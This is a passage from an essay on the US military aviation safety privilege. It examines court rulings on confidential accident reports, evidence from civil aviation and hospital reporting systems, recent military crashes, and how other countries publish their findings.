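Manufacturers have a further defense under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A company can escape liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. Both sides therefore need to find out what the military and the company knew about the danger, and a safety report may help show this.

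*Feres* also makes that report harder to get. In most cases it prevents injured service members from suing the government, which leaves them to sue somebody else, and the *Machin* court thought the case for privilege was especially strong when the government was not a party to the lawsuit.

### When a judge reads the report

In June 2017, a falling pipe assembly injured Lewis Mocaby while he was working on a barge during the renovation of the Olmsted Dam in Illinois. An Army board investigated the accident for the Army Corps of Engineers. Mocaby requested the board's report under FOIA and received a copy with the conclusions and recommendations blacked out. After he sued the government, including the Corps, and several contractors, he got a copy with fewer redactions and asked the court for the rest. He mainly wanted to know how the investigators had re-enacted the accident and what had happened.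 Two witnesses disagreed about whether there had been a re-enactment.

In *Mocaby v. USA et al*, decided in November 2021 in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois, Magistrate Judge Gilbert Sison read the unredacted pages privately. The government relied partly on the "deliberative process" privilege, which protects officials' internal advice across the government. Sison weighed how relevant the pages were, whether Mocaby could get the same evidence elsewhere, what role the government played in the case, how serious the issues were, and how much disclosure might discourage frank discussion.

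He went through the report almost sentence by sentence. He ordered the Army to release one sentence on the direct cause of the accident and another on the result of a test in which investigators rolled the pipe, because both were factual. He let it keep the redactions on eight pages where the facts were intertwined with recommendations. Mocaby had little need for those pages, because he could already tell from the part he had that a re-enactment had taken place.

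The government also claimed the military safety privilege over seventeen items, including summaries of witness interviews, and Sison ordered it to disclose all of them. The investigators had not promised confidentiality to any witness. The government argued that the items were privileged as deliberations anyway, but he found no deliberations or policy recommendations in them. He also read *Machin* as strongly implying that the privilege covers only Air Force accidents, or at most accidents involving military aircraft. The government had not identified any similar safety program that disclosure would put at risk.

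The Department of Defense lets investigators promise confidentiality after mishaps with many complex systems other than aircraft. A magistrate judge's order does not bind other courts, but Sison's reasoning casts doubt on whether every court would honor those promises. If an agency made the same promise to an engineer after an AI control incident, a court might not honor it unless Congress passed a law to back it up.

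The judge was more deferential in *Fontalvo et al v. Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation et al* (2016), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. Staff Sergeant Alexis Fontalvo, a Marine, had died when a helicopter's landing gear retracted while he was underneath it, and his family sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer. Sikorsky wanted the Navy's complete safety report and asked the court to read it privately to check the claim of privilege. The judge agreed that the Navy had not explained its claim properly but refused the request for the time being. The Navy was not a party, had already produced thousands of documents and made key witnesses available, and had yet to make a formal claim of privilege for the court to rule on. The judge warned that Sikorsky might have to pay a penalty if it came back with a speculative request and lost.

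A criminal defendant has a stronger claim than either Mocaby or Sikorsky. A 1973 Air Force regulation, which the Supreme Court quoted in *Weber*, acknowledged that the accused at a court-martial can get a court order for any statement that a witness against him has given to federal investigators. If the F-15 mechanic's supervisor told the safety board something in confidence and then testified against the mechanic, the defense could use this rule to ask for the earlier statement. The Marine Corps warned its prosecutors, with good reason, that the privilege can cause them to lose a case.

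### What the judges knew about candor

The privilege depends on a prediction that witnesses would say less if their statements could be disclosed. In *Machin*, the main evidence for this was the Inspector General's statement. The judges had not seen any of the accident report, and their opinion does not mention any witness who had held back. They had no better evidence for their belief that Air Force mechanics would write the same reports with or without secrecy. A mechanic examining wreckage might well hesitate to record that a friend had made a fatal mistake.

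Later cases added little evidence. The judge in *McFadden* noted that the Army's affidavit was "modeled upon" those from *Machin* and another case. He thought disclosure had only a slight chance of interfering with future investigations, though he cited no data for that either. Two decades after *Machin*, a general used much of the Inspector General's language in an affidavit the Air Force filed in *Weber*, including the claim that the safety program had "contributed greatly" to a "continuously decreasing" accident rate. The companies did not contradict him.

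The Justice Department offered figures showing that the Air Force lost 665 aircraft and 781 lives in mishaps in 1950, and 83 aircraft and 77 lives in 1979. The Air Force credited its safety program, but these raw totals aren't adjusted for how much it flew each year, and aircraft and training also changed over those three decades. Even if the safety investigations saved many lives, the totals don't show how much was due to promises of confidentiality and how much to examining wreckage and fixing what was broken.

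When its opponents questioned the evidence, the Justice Department replied that it had no obligation to prove "a sound empirical basis" for the privilege, and that common sense and the affidavits were enough. It was probably right about its legal obligation, since the case depended on what FOIA exempted.

Weber Aircraft had objected that the NTSB investigates civilian crashes without privileged statements. The government answered in its brief that the NTSB, unlike a military safety board, can compel witnesses to testify. But it acknowledged in a footnote that the Air Force could order its own members and employees to testify. Only outsiders, such as manufacturers' representatives, testified voluntarily. The government's argument therefore applies better to the company engineers in *Machin* than to the airman who rigged Hoover's parachute.

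An order to testify can make a mechanic answer questions, subject to his right not to incriminate himself, but it cannot make him volunteer a hunch. The brief quoted a 1977 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, imagined a crew chief who suspects that a pilot was unwell before a fatal flight but is not sure enough to swear to it. He might sensibly leave this out under oath. A safety board would want to hear it, because the board can check the suspicion against medical records and other witnesses. This example is a better argument for confidentiality than the accident totals, although it is hypothetical.

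In *Weber*, the Supreme Court suggested that the privilege might keep very little from the public, because the government would never have obtained information from witnesses who would not talk without a promise of confidentiality. But if a witness would have talked anyway, the promise hides information that the public could have learned. The Air Force of the 1970s gave its assurance to safety witnesses in general, so it must have covered both kinds of witness. Today's rule against blanket promises fits the Court's reasoning better, but it still depends on an investigator's guess about what the witness would have said without the promise.

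## Does confidentiality make people report more, and does that make systems safer?

The case for a safety privilege depends on two claims, that people report more, and more honestly, when nobody can use their words against them, and that the extra information prevents accidents. Either could be true without the other. Mechanics might report every mistake and the air force might still change nothing. Accidents might also fall because the air force bought better aircraft, even if its mechanics reported nothing.

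The armed forces seldom let outsiders see confidential statements, so most of the public evidence comes from civil aviation and hospitals.

### How NASA's reporting system works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early on the way into Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

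The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a reporting program in 1975, but most aviation organizations opposed it. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA then asked NASA, which researches aviation but cannot punish pilots, to receive and hold the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

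Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes using it in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought the controller had cleared him into busy airspace when in fact she or he had told him to stay out. He clipped a corner of it and reported himself to NASA. A report like his goes through these steps:

1. The pilot files online or on paper. The form includes an identification strip with his name and contact details.
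2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it sends the report, with the name still on it, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board.
3. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They may telephone the pilot for details, and they can send an anonymous alert to whoever is able to fix the hazard.
4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof that he filed, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify him or others.
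5. Analysts choose some reports for closer study and add them to a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

The analysts include retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA does not ask NASA for reports and may not use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. He also gets limited immunity if the FAA learns of his mistake in another way, such as from radar. The FAA can still find that he broke a rule, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not fine him or suspend his license if he meets four conditions:

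- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that he was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years.
- He filed within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it.

The FAA and a pilot can disagree about whether the pilot qualifies for the waiver. The FAA suspended Richard Boeta's airline transport certificate for sixty days, and the safety board upheld the suspension. Boeta won only in a second round of appeals, when Judge Wiener ruled for a federal appeals court in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* that the board had wrongly rejected his claim to the waiver.

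NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects reports of events that hurt nobody and excludes accidents. Air Force investigators, by contrast, can promise confidentiality after a crash but not in a hazard investigation. The evidence from ASRS therefore applies better to a mechanic who notices crossed rods before takeoff than to one whose mistake has killed a pilot.

### What the number of reports can tell us

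ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. The monthly average was 8,841 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) lists 11,992 reports for June 2026, of which mechanics filed 289. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

That growth suggests many people trust the system, but other factors also affect the total. Reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Airlines have also made filing easier. NASA estimated in its 2025 *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office that ASRS would receive about 126,000 reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 of them from their own reporting programs, and individuals would file only 18,900 directly. Most reporters would therefore already have told their employer's program. When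 an airline starts forwarding its pilots' reports, NASA's total rises even if the pilots are no more candid than before.

The limited immunity also gives a pilot a selfish reason to file when he thinks radar has recorded his violation. Such a report may still be useful. Radar could show the FAA that Accascina had entered the airspace, but not that he had misheard the controller.

The immunity was broader in the 1970s, when one timely report generally protected everyone involved in an incident from FAA discipline. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing this "blanket immunity", which the agency thought hindered enforcement. Aviation groups objected, and he compromised. Today each person must file a report to get the waiver. Reporting has grown enormously since then, so such broad immunity was probably not essential to getting reports, although air traffic has grown as well.

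### Denmark loses confidentiality and restores it

Denmark offers better evidence because its pilots and controllers lost their confidentiality and later got it back. In 1997, the country's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what was in their reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, shows that there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

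Parliament then unanimously changed the law. Under the system that took effect in August 2001, the law requires pilots, controllers and others to report safety problems. It also bars the authorities from disclosing the reports and prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the reporter must file within 72 hours to get this protection. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to drugs or alcohol.

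| What people reported | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of operational problems | Voluntary reports | More than 75 percent higher over two years |
| All controllers' reports | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Controllers' reports of aircraft too close together | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |

The jump from 15 to 980 reports exaggerates the change. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have been about aircraft that came too close together, and Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) notes that the new system brought in types of event that nobody had reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, the one category with figures for both years, roughly tripled.

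That increase can't be attributed to confidentiality alone either. The law now also required controllers to report. Their employer, Naviair, wrote to every controller, held briefings, let them file from any of its computers, and set up a department to investigate reports and tell people the outcome. Any of these changes could have increased reporting by itself.

The fall in reports in the 1990s is more persuasive, because the main change that Christensen describes is the loss of confidentiality. Airlines were angry with the regulator, so some of the fall may have been a protest, and there was no comparison group. But the number of safety problems in Danish aviation seems unlikely to have halved in two years.

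Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern elsewhere. Reporting rises sharply when a system becomes confidential, and it falls or even stops when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who reported. In 2000, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a runway incident at Amsterdam's airport. FlightGlobal cited the Dutch air traffic agency's experience afterwards as evidence that the lesson people learn from prosecutions is "keep your head down".

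All of these figures count reports, not how honest they are. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry group, argues in a review (ACSF, 2026) that pilots give fuller accounts, including of their own errors, when a report cannot lead to enforcement. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing protected and unprotected accounts of similar events.

### The European rule and the hospitals

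The European Union adopted a similar approach in a 2003 directive, which it replaced with Regulation 376/2014, in application since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed types of event within 72 hours, and their organizations then have another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Organizations must also provide a channel for voluntary reports of other hazards.

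The regulation combines this duty with a just culture. It bars member states from bringing proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report, and it limits employers' power to punish staff on the basis of a report. Neither protection covers willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law also still applies, so a controller may run a greater risk by reporting in one country than in another.

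It would be hard to use the regulation to test whether confidentiality increases reporting, because the duty to report and the protection apply together. Reports might rise only because the law requires them.

Hospital researchers can compare many workplaces. In South Australia, Evans and colleagues (2007) compared two groups of ten hospital units. Only one group introduced staff training, more ways to report and better feedback, and its inpatient units gained about 60 more reports per 10,000 patient-days than those in the other group. This design is stronger than Denmark's before-and-after comparison, but the study also tested several changes together. In England, Howell and colleagues (2015) found that hospitals where more staff thought reports stayed confidential had higher reporting rates. The correlation was weak, at about 0.26 where 1 is a perfect correlation.

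Fear may not be the main reason hospital staff fail to report. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department examined cases in which hospital care had harmed Medicare patients and found that staff had reported only about 14 percent of them. Hospital administrators said that in 62 percent of all the cases, staff had not thought the event was something they should report. If a nurse thinks a fall or an infection is a normal part of hospital care, a clearer definition of what to report would help more than confidentiality.

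### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an Air Force mechanic crosses the F-15's control rods, notices before takeoff, and quietly fixes them. Suppose also that he cares only about himself. Should he report the mistake? The numbers below are invented.

If his commander punishes him for a mistake he reported, he loses 60 days' pay. If he hides the mistake and someone finds out, he loses 90. The time and embarrassment of filing a report are as bad for him as losing one day's pay. His expected loss is the chance of punishment multiplied by the pay he would lose, plus one day's pay if he reports.

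With privilege, his commander can punish him only if someone else independently reveals the mistake, and with immunity not at all.

| Chance that someone else reveals the mistake | Stay silent | Report, no protection | Report, privilege | Report, immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.9 days | 61 days | 1.6 days | 1 day |
| 10 percent | 9 days | 61 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| 80 percent | 72 days | 61 days | 49 days | 1 day |

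If he has an 80 percent chance of being caught, he should report even without protection. Protection changes his decision at 10 percent, where an unprotected report would leave him much worse off than silence, but a privileged report would leave him better off. At 1 percent, silence is his best option even if he has immunity.

The promise also has to be believable. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent and he thinks there is a separate 5 percent chance that his privileged report will leak and be used against him, his risk of punishment if he reports rises to 14.5 percent. He now expects to lose 9.7 days by reporting, compared with 9 by staying silent, so he doesn't report. This may be why reporting can collapse after a single prosecution.

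A legal duty to report can help when discovery is unlikely. If the penalty for hiding a mistake doubles to 180 days, silence at a 1 percent chance of discovery carries an expected loss of 1.8 days, which is more than for either kind of protected report. Denmark's combination of a duty and protection makes sense on these numbers, because the duty raises the expected loss from silence while the protection lowers the expected loss from reporting.

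Real mechanics also care about the pilot. Accascina thinks people volunteer problems only when they believe the information will make things safer. A mechanic who knew that earlier reports about the rods had changed nothing might decide that another report wasn't worth even one day's trouble.

### Do more reports prevent accidents?

The TWA crash is a good argument for sharing reports of near misses, but a weaker one for confidentiality. The United crew had already told their airline what happened but had no way to tell everybody else.

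NASA can point to hazards that were fixed after its alerts. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather and move it closer to the runway's edge. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them. NASA also credits ASRS with helping to shape the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from nonessential activities during critical phases of flight.

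These are real improvements, but NASA doesn't know how many accidents they prevented and says that such numbers "are unknowable". It issued 35 alerts in June 2026, but it cannot order anyone to act on them. Two months later, its newsletter printed a controller's plea about small planes crossing the path of jets landing at Teterboro, New Jersey. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. NASA doesn't verify the reports it prints, but if this one is accurate, controllers had spoken up about the problem for years and it still hadn't been fixed.

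Denmark tried to measure an improvement in safety. Its new reports revealed many cases in which aircraft might have strayed onto runways, so the regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Analysts traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported runway incursions by Danish private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

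The campaign may well have worked. But the rise in 2003 probably came at least partly from pilots and controllers paying more attention, and the later fall could mean they had lost interest in reporting such events. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, close to the 3,617 of 2002, which makes a general loss of interest less likely. Even so, the regulator was using reports to measure both the size of the problem and the effect of the campaign.

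The FAA had made a worse mistake with similar data. After the government fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the agency cited falling reports of near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to get the original reports and found that the FAA had left many out of its database. The agency then raised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984 (Moore 1987, *Aviation Safety*). Near collisions had in fact been rising, and outsiders could discover this only because the law let them see the original reports.

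Even the corrected figures were a poor measure of danger. The FAA counted any event that a pilot considered a near collision, however far apart the aircraft were. It found no correlation between these reports and actual collisions. In 1985, when reports reached 777, there were 24 midair collisions, the second-lowest total in twenty years.

A fall in reports can be just as hard to interpret. When reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's program declined in 2025, the group told AIN (2025) that the cause could be the season, better training, safer flying or lower employee participation. Its 2026 review concludes that the reports help show where risk is concentrated, but not how much the risk has changed.

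Some systems have also improved without more reporting. According to FlightGlobal, an independent study for Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, found that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on the lack of just-culture protection in most European countries. But the study mostly measured whether countries were meeting safety requirements, so it doesn't show that accidents fell.

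The English hospital study found no significant association between reporting rates and patient deaths. This doesn't prove that reporting is useless, because a safe hospital may encourage staff to report while a dangerous one has more to report, and the two effects could cancel out.

On this evidence, confidentiality probably increases reporting, especially where people have lost it and then regained it. The evidence that more reporting prevents accidents is weaker. It consists mostly of individual hazards that someone repaired, and such repairs depend on someone having the authority and money to make them.

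### Why military mishap rates do not settle the question

US military aviation has become more dangerous in recent years. The rate of the most severe accidents per 100,000 flight hours was 55 percent higher in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2020, according to Pentagon figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren released in 2025. *Severe non-combat military aviation 'mishaps' up from 2025, data shows* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported in late July that accidents across all branches had already passed the previous year's total, though that comparison is not adjusted for flying hours.

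The safety privilege was in force from 2020 to 2024, so it cannot explain why accidents were worse at the end of that period than at the start. There is also no similar air force without a privilege to compare. The rise in accidents is therefore not evidence that the privilege failed, and there is no basis for claiming that accidents would have risen further without it.

Many other things did change or differ between units. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which Congress created, studied more than 6,000 mishaps from 2013 to 2018 that killed 198 people. In its 2020 report, it blamed a combination of problems, including too few flying hours, a relentless pace of operations, unpredictable funding and a shortage of experienced maintainers. Candid witnesses could describe those problems to a safety board, but the board had no power to fix staffing or funding.

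The most severe mishaps are also a poor test of candor, because nobody can hide a death or a destroyed aircraft. Underreporting is a bigger risk with minor damage and near misses, where a mechanic can sometimes fix the problem and say nothing. If candor improved, reports of those events would rise at first, and the service would look less safe. Changes in definitions can also distort the trend. When a service raises the damage threshold for a Class A mishap, some accidents drop out of the category even if flying is no safer.

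The services have trouble using even the information they already have. The commission called for a joint safety council to coordinate the services' separate safety programs, and Congress created one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2025 that the military had left known safety risks with the V-22 Osprey unresolved and that the services flying it did not routinely share important safety information.

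A fairer test of the privilege would compare what witnesses say with and without a promise of confidentiality after similar accidents, and track whether the extra information led to a repair. The Air Force records which witnesses received promises and what its boards recommended. Researchers with access to the privileged files could start with these records, though they would have to account for investigators giving promises to the most reluctant witnesses.

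## What has secrecy cost, and do other countries publish more?

Even if secrecy makes witnesses more candid, it also means that relatives may never learn why someone died and outsiders can't check whether a service fixed the fault. The safety privilege shouldn't be blamed for all of this harm, though, because an armed force may also withhold an accident report to guard military secrets or avoid embarrassment.

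### The B-29 report

On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

The Air Force first justified withholding the accident report by citing its own regulations, which restricted the use of such reports. After the trial judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force added that the bomber had been on a highly secret mission. The judge offered to read the report privately, but the government would not let him, so he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

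In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that judgment 6–3. It held that the government can withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that releasing it would expose military secrets. Once the government has shown such a danger, a judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even in private. The justices, who had not read the report either, thought the widows could question the surviving crew members instead. The widows settled for $170,000.

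The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. In 2000, Judith Loether, who was a baby when her father died in the crash, found a copy through the internet. The report mentioned the secret equipment but did not explain how it worked. Most of the report concerned the aircraft and the crew. The Air Force had ordered changes to B-29 engines to reduce a fire hazard, but nobody had made them on this aircraft. The investigators concluded that the plane had not been safe to fly and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on what to do in an emergency.

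Loether and other relatives asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the government had deceived the justices. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a federal appeals court refused. To reopen a judgment that old, the families had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived it. The judges thought the Air Force's sworn statements could reasonably be read as claiming that the report would reveal how the test equipment worked and also how a B-29 worked, which was sensitive in the early Cold War. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

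*Reynolds* remains good law. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a dispute over evidence of CIA detention, Justice Neil Gorsuch recounted in his dissent what the B-29 report turned out to contain. He used it to argue that judges should examine secrecy claims more skeptically, but only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined him.

The widows lost because of the state secrets privilege, which is separate from the safety privilege. Under *Machin*, decided ten years later, a judge can read a disputed safety report that contains no military secrets and release the factual parts. A judge who had read the B-29 report in 1950 could have blacked out the references to the equipment and given the widows the pages about the engines. Instead, the families waited half a century to learn that the Air Force had known about the fire hazard.

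### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB led the investigation. Five weeks in, it publicly urged the FAA to keep helicopters off part of the helicopter route when airplanes were using the runway the jet had been approaching. In January 2026 it approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations at a public meeting, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

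*Army investigation into deadly midair collision made public after months of pressure* (Skores, 2026) describes a 50-page report on the Army's own investigation. The report is dated May 14, 2026, but the public could not read it until October 8, almost five months later.

The two reports agree on many facts but differ in emphasis. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the FAA first in its probable cause, for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the danger. The board also blamed the overloaded control tower, the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. It blamed the Army for not making sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude.

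The lieutenant general who wrote the Army's report also found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", but he gave most weight to two broken radio transmissions that kept the helicopter crew from identifying the jet. *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that the Army faulted the controller for not giving the helicopter crew more precise information and for not warning the jet's pilots. The Army also acknowledged its own failings. *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision* (Ryan, 2026) lists poor pilot training, a wrongly configured device that should have broadcast the helicopter's position, and inadequate tracking of near misses.

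#### Which investigation was it?

In its announcement, which Ryan links to, the Army calls this an "administrative investigation", its term for an inquiry on the legal or command side. The Army also published the findings on the causes, which it would have had to withhold if this had been a privileged safety report.

The safety privilege therefore does not explain the five-month delay, and it does not obviously explain the redactions, which could cover personal details or sensitive operations. Fear of losing a lawsuit is not a convincing reason either, because the government had already admitted fault in court in December 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congressional report finds Army at fault for Potomac plane crash*.

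News reports from October 8 disagree about whether the Army published the report, probably because they were written at different times. An early Associated Press story, which survives as KSL's *Army identifies systemic failures behind DC midair collision*, said the military had not released the report but had shared it with many of the families. The Associated Press's later version, by Funk, says the Army released it that Thursday, hours after the news agency had obtained a copy. The Army published the report only after families had campaigned for its release for months in daily social media posts.

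#### What the delay cost

The families had complained before the report came out. *Families of Those Killed in Black Hawk Collision with Jet Want More* (2025) describes relatives who had received no formal, organized communication from the Army since about a week after the crash. They pointed out that other agencies had found ways to talk to them without compromising an investigation. Horton's *Army lacks accountability in D.C. air disaster, families say* reports that dozens of relatives wrote to the Secretary of the Army, accusing the service of avoiding accountability.

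Thanks to the NTSB, the delay probably hid little about why the aircraft collided, but it hid more about how the Army judged itself. Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, complained that the Army had assigned responsibility broadly instead of to individuals, and he wanted to know who had made the decisions that let the risks persist. The NTSB does not try to answer that question, so the Army's inquiry was the families' best chance of an answer.

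The report also mattered to people elsewhere, because its author recommended that the Army examine its helicopter flights in other major cities for similar dangers. That review, which includes Los Angeles and the Seattle area, was still going on in October. Residents and airline passengers in those places could not ask about the review while the recommendation was secret.

An Army crash in Alaska better shows what the privilege itself conceals. In April 2023, two Apache helicopters collided in a mountain pass, killing three soldiers. Task & Purpose reported that, under Department of Defense rules, the Army Combat Readiness Center, which led the investigation, does not release its recommendations. The Associated Press got a version of the report through a records request, but that version gave details of the flight and did not cover possible causes of the collision.

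#### Silence before the crash

The NTSB also looked at what Army pilots had reported before the Washington collision. A company safety officer in the helicopter's battalion had filed one report of a hazard or near miss since taking the post in April 2024, and it was about a bird strike. The battalion's safety officer had heard no concerns about the Washington helicopter routes except one laser incident. Yet helicopters regularly flew above the permitted altitude on those routes, and other data showed repeated close encounters with airplanes.

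Army pilots could not file operational hazard reports anonymously, and the NTSB recommended that the Army examine what kept them from taking part in safety reporting. The F-15 mechanic would be similarly exposed if he caught his mistake before takeoff and reported it. Fear may not be the only reason pilots don't report hazards, since those who fly the same route every week can stop noticing that it is dangerous.

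The Army could also have learned from recorded flight data, which does not depend on anyone being brave enough to report a problem. A 2017 Department of Defense instruction told the services to set up programs to analyze such data but let them opt out if the cost outweighed the benefit. An official from the Combat Readiness Center testified at the NTSB's hearing that the Army's program was an "unfunded requirement".

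He and the safety officers gave these embarrassing answers to an agency that publishes evidence, which is a small counterexample to the claim that service members talk frankly only in confidence. But they were describing how their offices worked. None of them had to admit to a mistake that killed someone, and the three soldiers who might have had to do so died in the crash.

### The Osprey's gearbox

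The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all use it. In November 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Yakushima, Japan, killing all eight people aboard. The Air Force's accident investigation board published its report the following August, blaming a gearbox failure and the crew's decision to keep flying after repeated warnings of metal chips in the oil.

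The board also found that the office managing the aircraft had not adequately told the services what it knew about gearbox risks. Crews therefore had less reason to treat the warnings as urgent. The families learned of this finding from the public report, but only after the crash.

They could not read the safety board's separate analysis, its recommendations or any confidential statements. The privilege also keeps this material from the families suing over the 2022 Osprey crash, even though the board's view of what the manufacturers knew could help or hurt their claim.

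Officials discussed the failed gear at an open House subcommittee hearing in June 2024, so classification cannot have been the main barrier. But members of Congress still depended on the Pentagon to tell them which known risks it had left unresolved. The Government Accountability Office gave them an independent answer in its December 2025 report, which criticized unresolved risks and poor information sharing between the services. The Navy's aviation command published its own review at about the same time and acknowledged that the aircraft's overall risk had been growing since it entered service.

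Poor information sharing was therefore the main problem before the crashes. The safety privilege didn't prevent the services from sharing what they knew, because they may share privileged findings with each other. An Air Force crew could have learned everything the Marine Corps knew about the gearbox without anyone breaking a promise to a witness.

But the privilege can make poor sharing harder for outsiders to notice. If a safety board recommends a new gearbox and nobody buys one, the recommendation and the failure to act on it both stay secret. After the Washington collision, by contrast, the NTSB told the Army in a letter that it was pleased with progress on seven of its eight recommendations, while the FAA had failed to implement roughly a third of those addressed to it. Relatives could take those figures to Congress. Nobody outside the services can compile similar figures for the Osprey's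 safety boards.

### What three other countries publish

Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also need frank witnesses, yet all three publish more of what their safety investigators conclude.

| Country | What the public can read | How the law or the service protects witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The facts, plus a separate accident board's opinion of the cause | The safety board's analysis and confidential statements stay secret, and the services may use them only to prevent mishaps. |
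| Britain | The inquiry's account of the causes and its recommendations, with redactions | The services generally cannot use a witness's evidence against him in disciplinary proceedings. |
| Canada | The safety investigators' facts, analysis, causes and preventive measures | Investigators keep witnesses' statements out of the public report and use them for safety. |
| Netherlands | An independent civilian board's conclusions and recommendations | Courts and disciplinary bodies may not use the statements or the board's report as evidence. |

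#### Britain

Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 and regulations from 2008 replaced the services' boards of inquiry with "service inquiries". For serious accidents, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, a body inside the Ministry of Defence, appoints a panel to find out what happened and recommend ways to prevent a recurrence. The panel does not assign blame. It can require service members to give evidence, and anyone whose reputation is at stake can take part in the proceedings.

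The inquiry into a lost F-35 shows how much can be made public. In November 2021, the jet failed to gain enough speed as it left the deck of the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and fell into the Mediterranean. The pilot ejected safely. The panel concluded that a protective cover left in an air intake had blocked airflow to the engine. The ministry published the report in August 2023, including its criticism of how the ship kept track of such covers, but removed names and some sensitive passages.

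This accident closely resembles the imagined F-15 crash, because in both somebody on the ground made a simple mistake that the system around him made easy to miss. In the United States, a safety board's explanation of why the cover stayed in place would be privileged. British readers can see the panel's reasoning, but not the name of the person who missed the cover.

Britain's Ministry of Defence also takes a bigger legal risk than the US Air Force when it publishes a frank report, because British service members and their families have been able to sue it for negligence since 1987. In the United States, *Feres* prevents such suits.

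British openness has limits, because the government can withhold evidence that people may need to challenge an unjust public finding. In June 1994, a Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing 29 people. Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation found the dead pilots grossly negligent. In 2011, after a review by the retired judge Lord Philip, the government set that finding aside because the evidence did not justify it. Relatives are still campaigning to see files that the government has closed until 2094.

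#### Canada

Canada's system is the closest match to the US one. Its military flight safety investigators work only to prevent accidents, while separate inquiries deal with discipline and administration. Like US safety reports, the investigators' reports have a factual part followed by a part with analysis and conclusions. Canada publishes both parts. Under a notice at the front of each report, everything except the factual part may be used only for preventing accidents.

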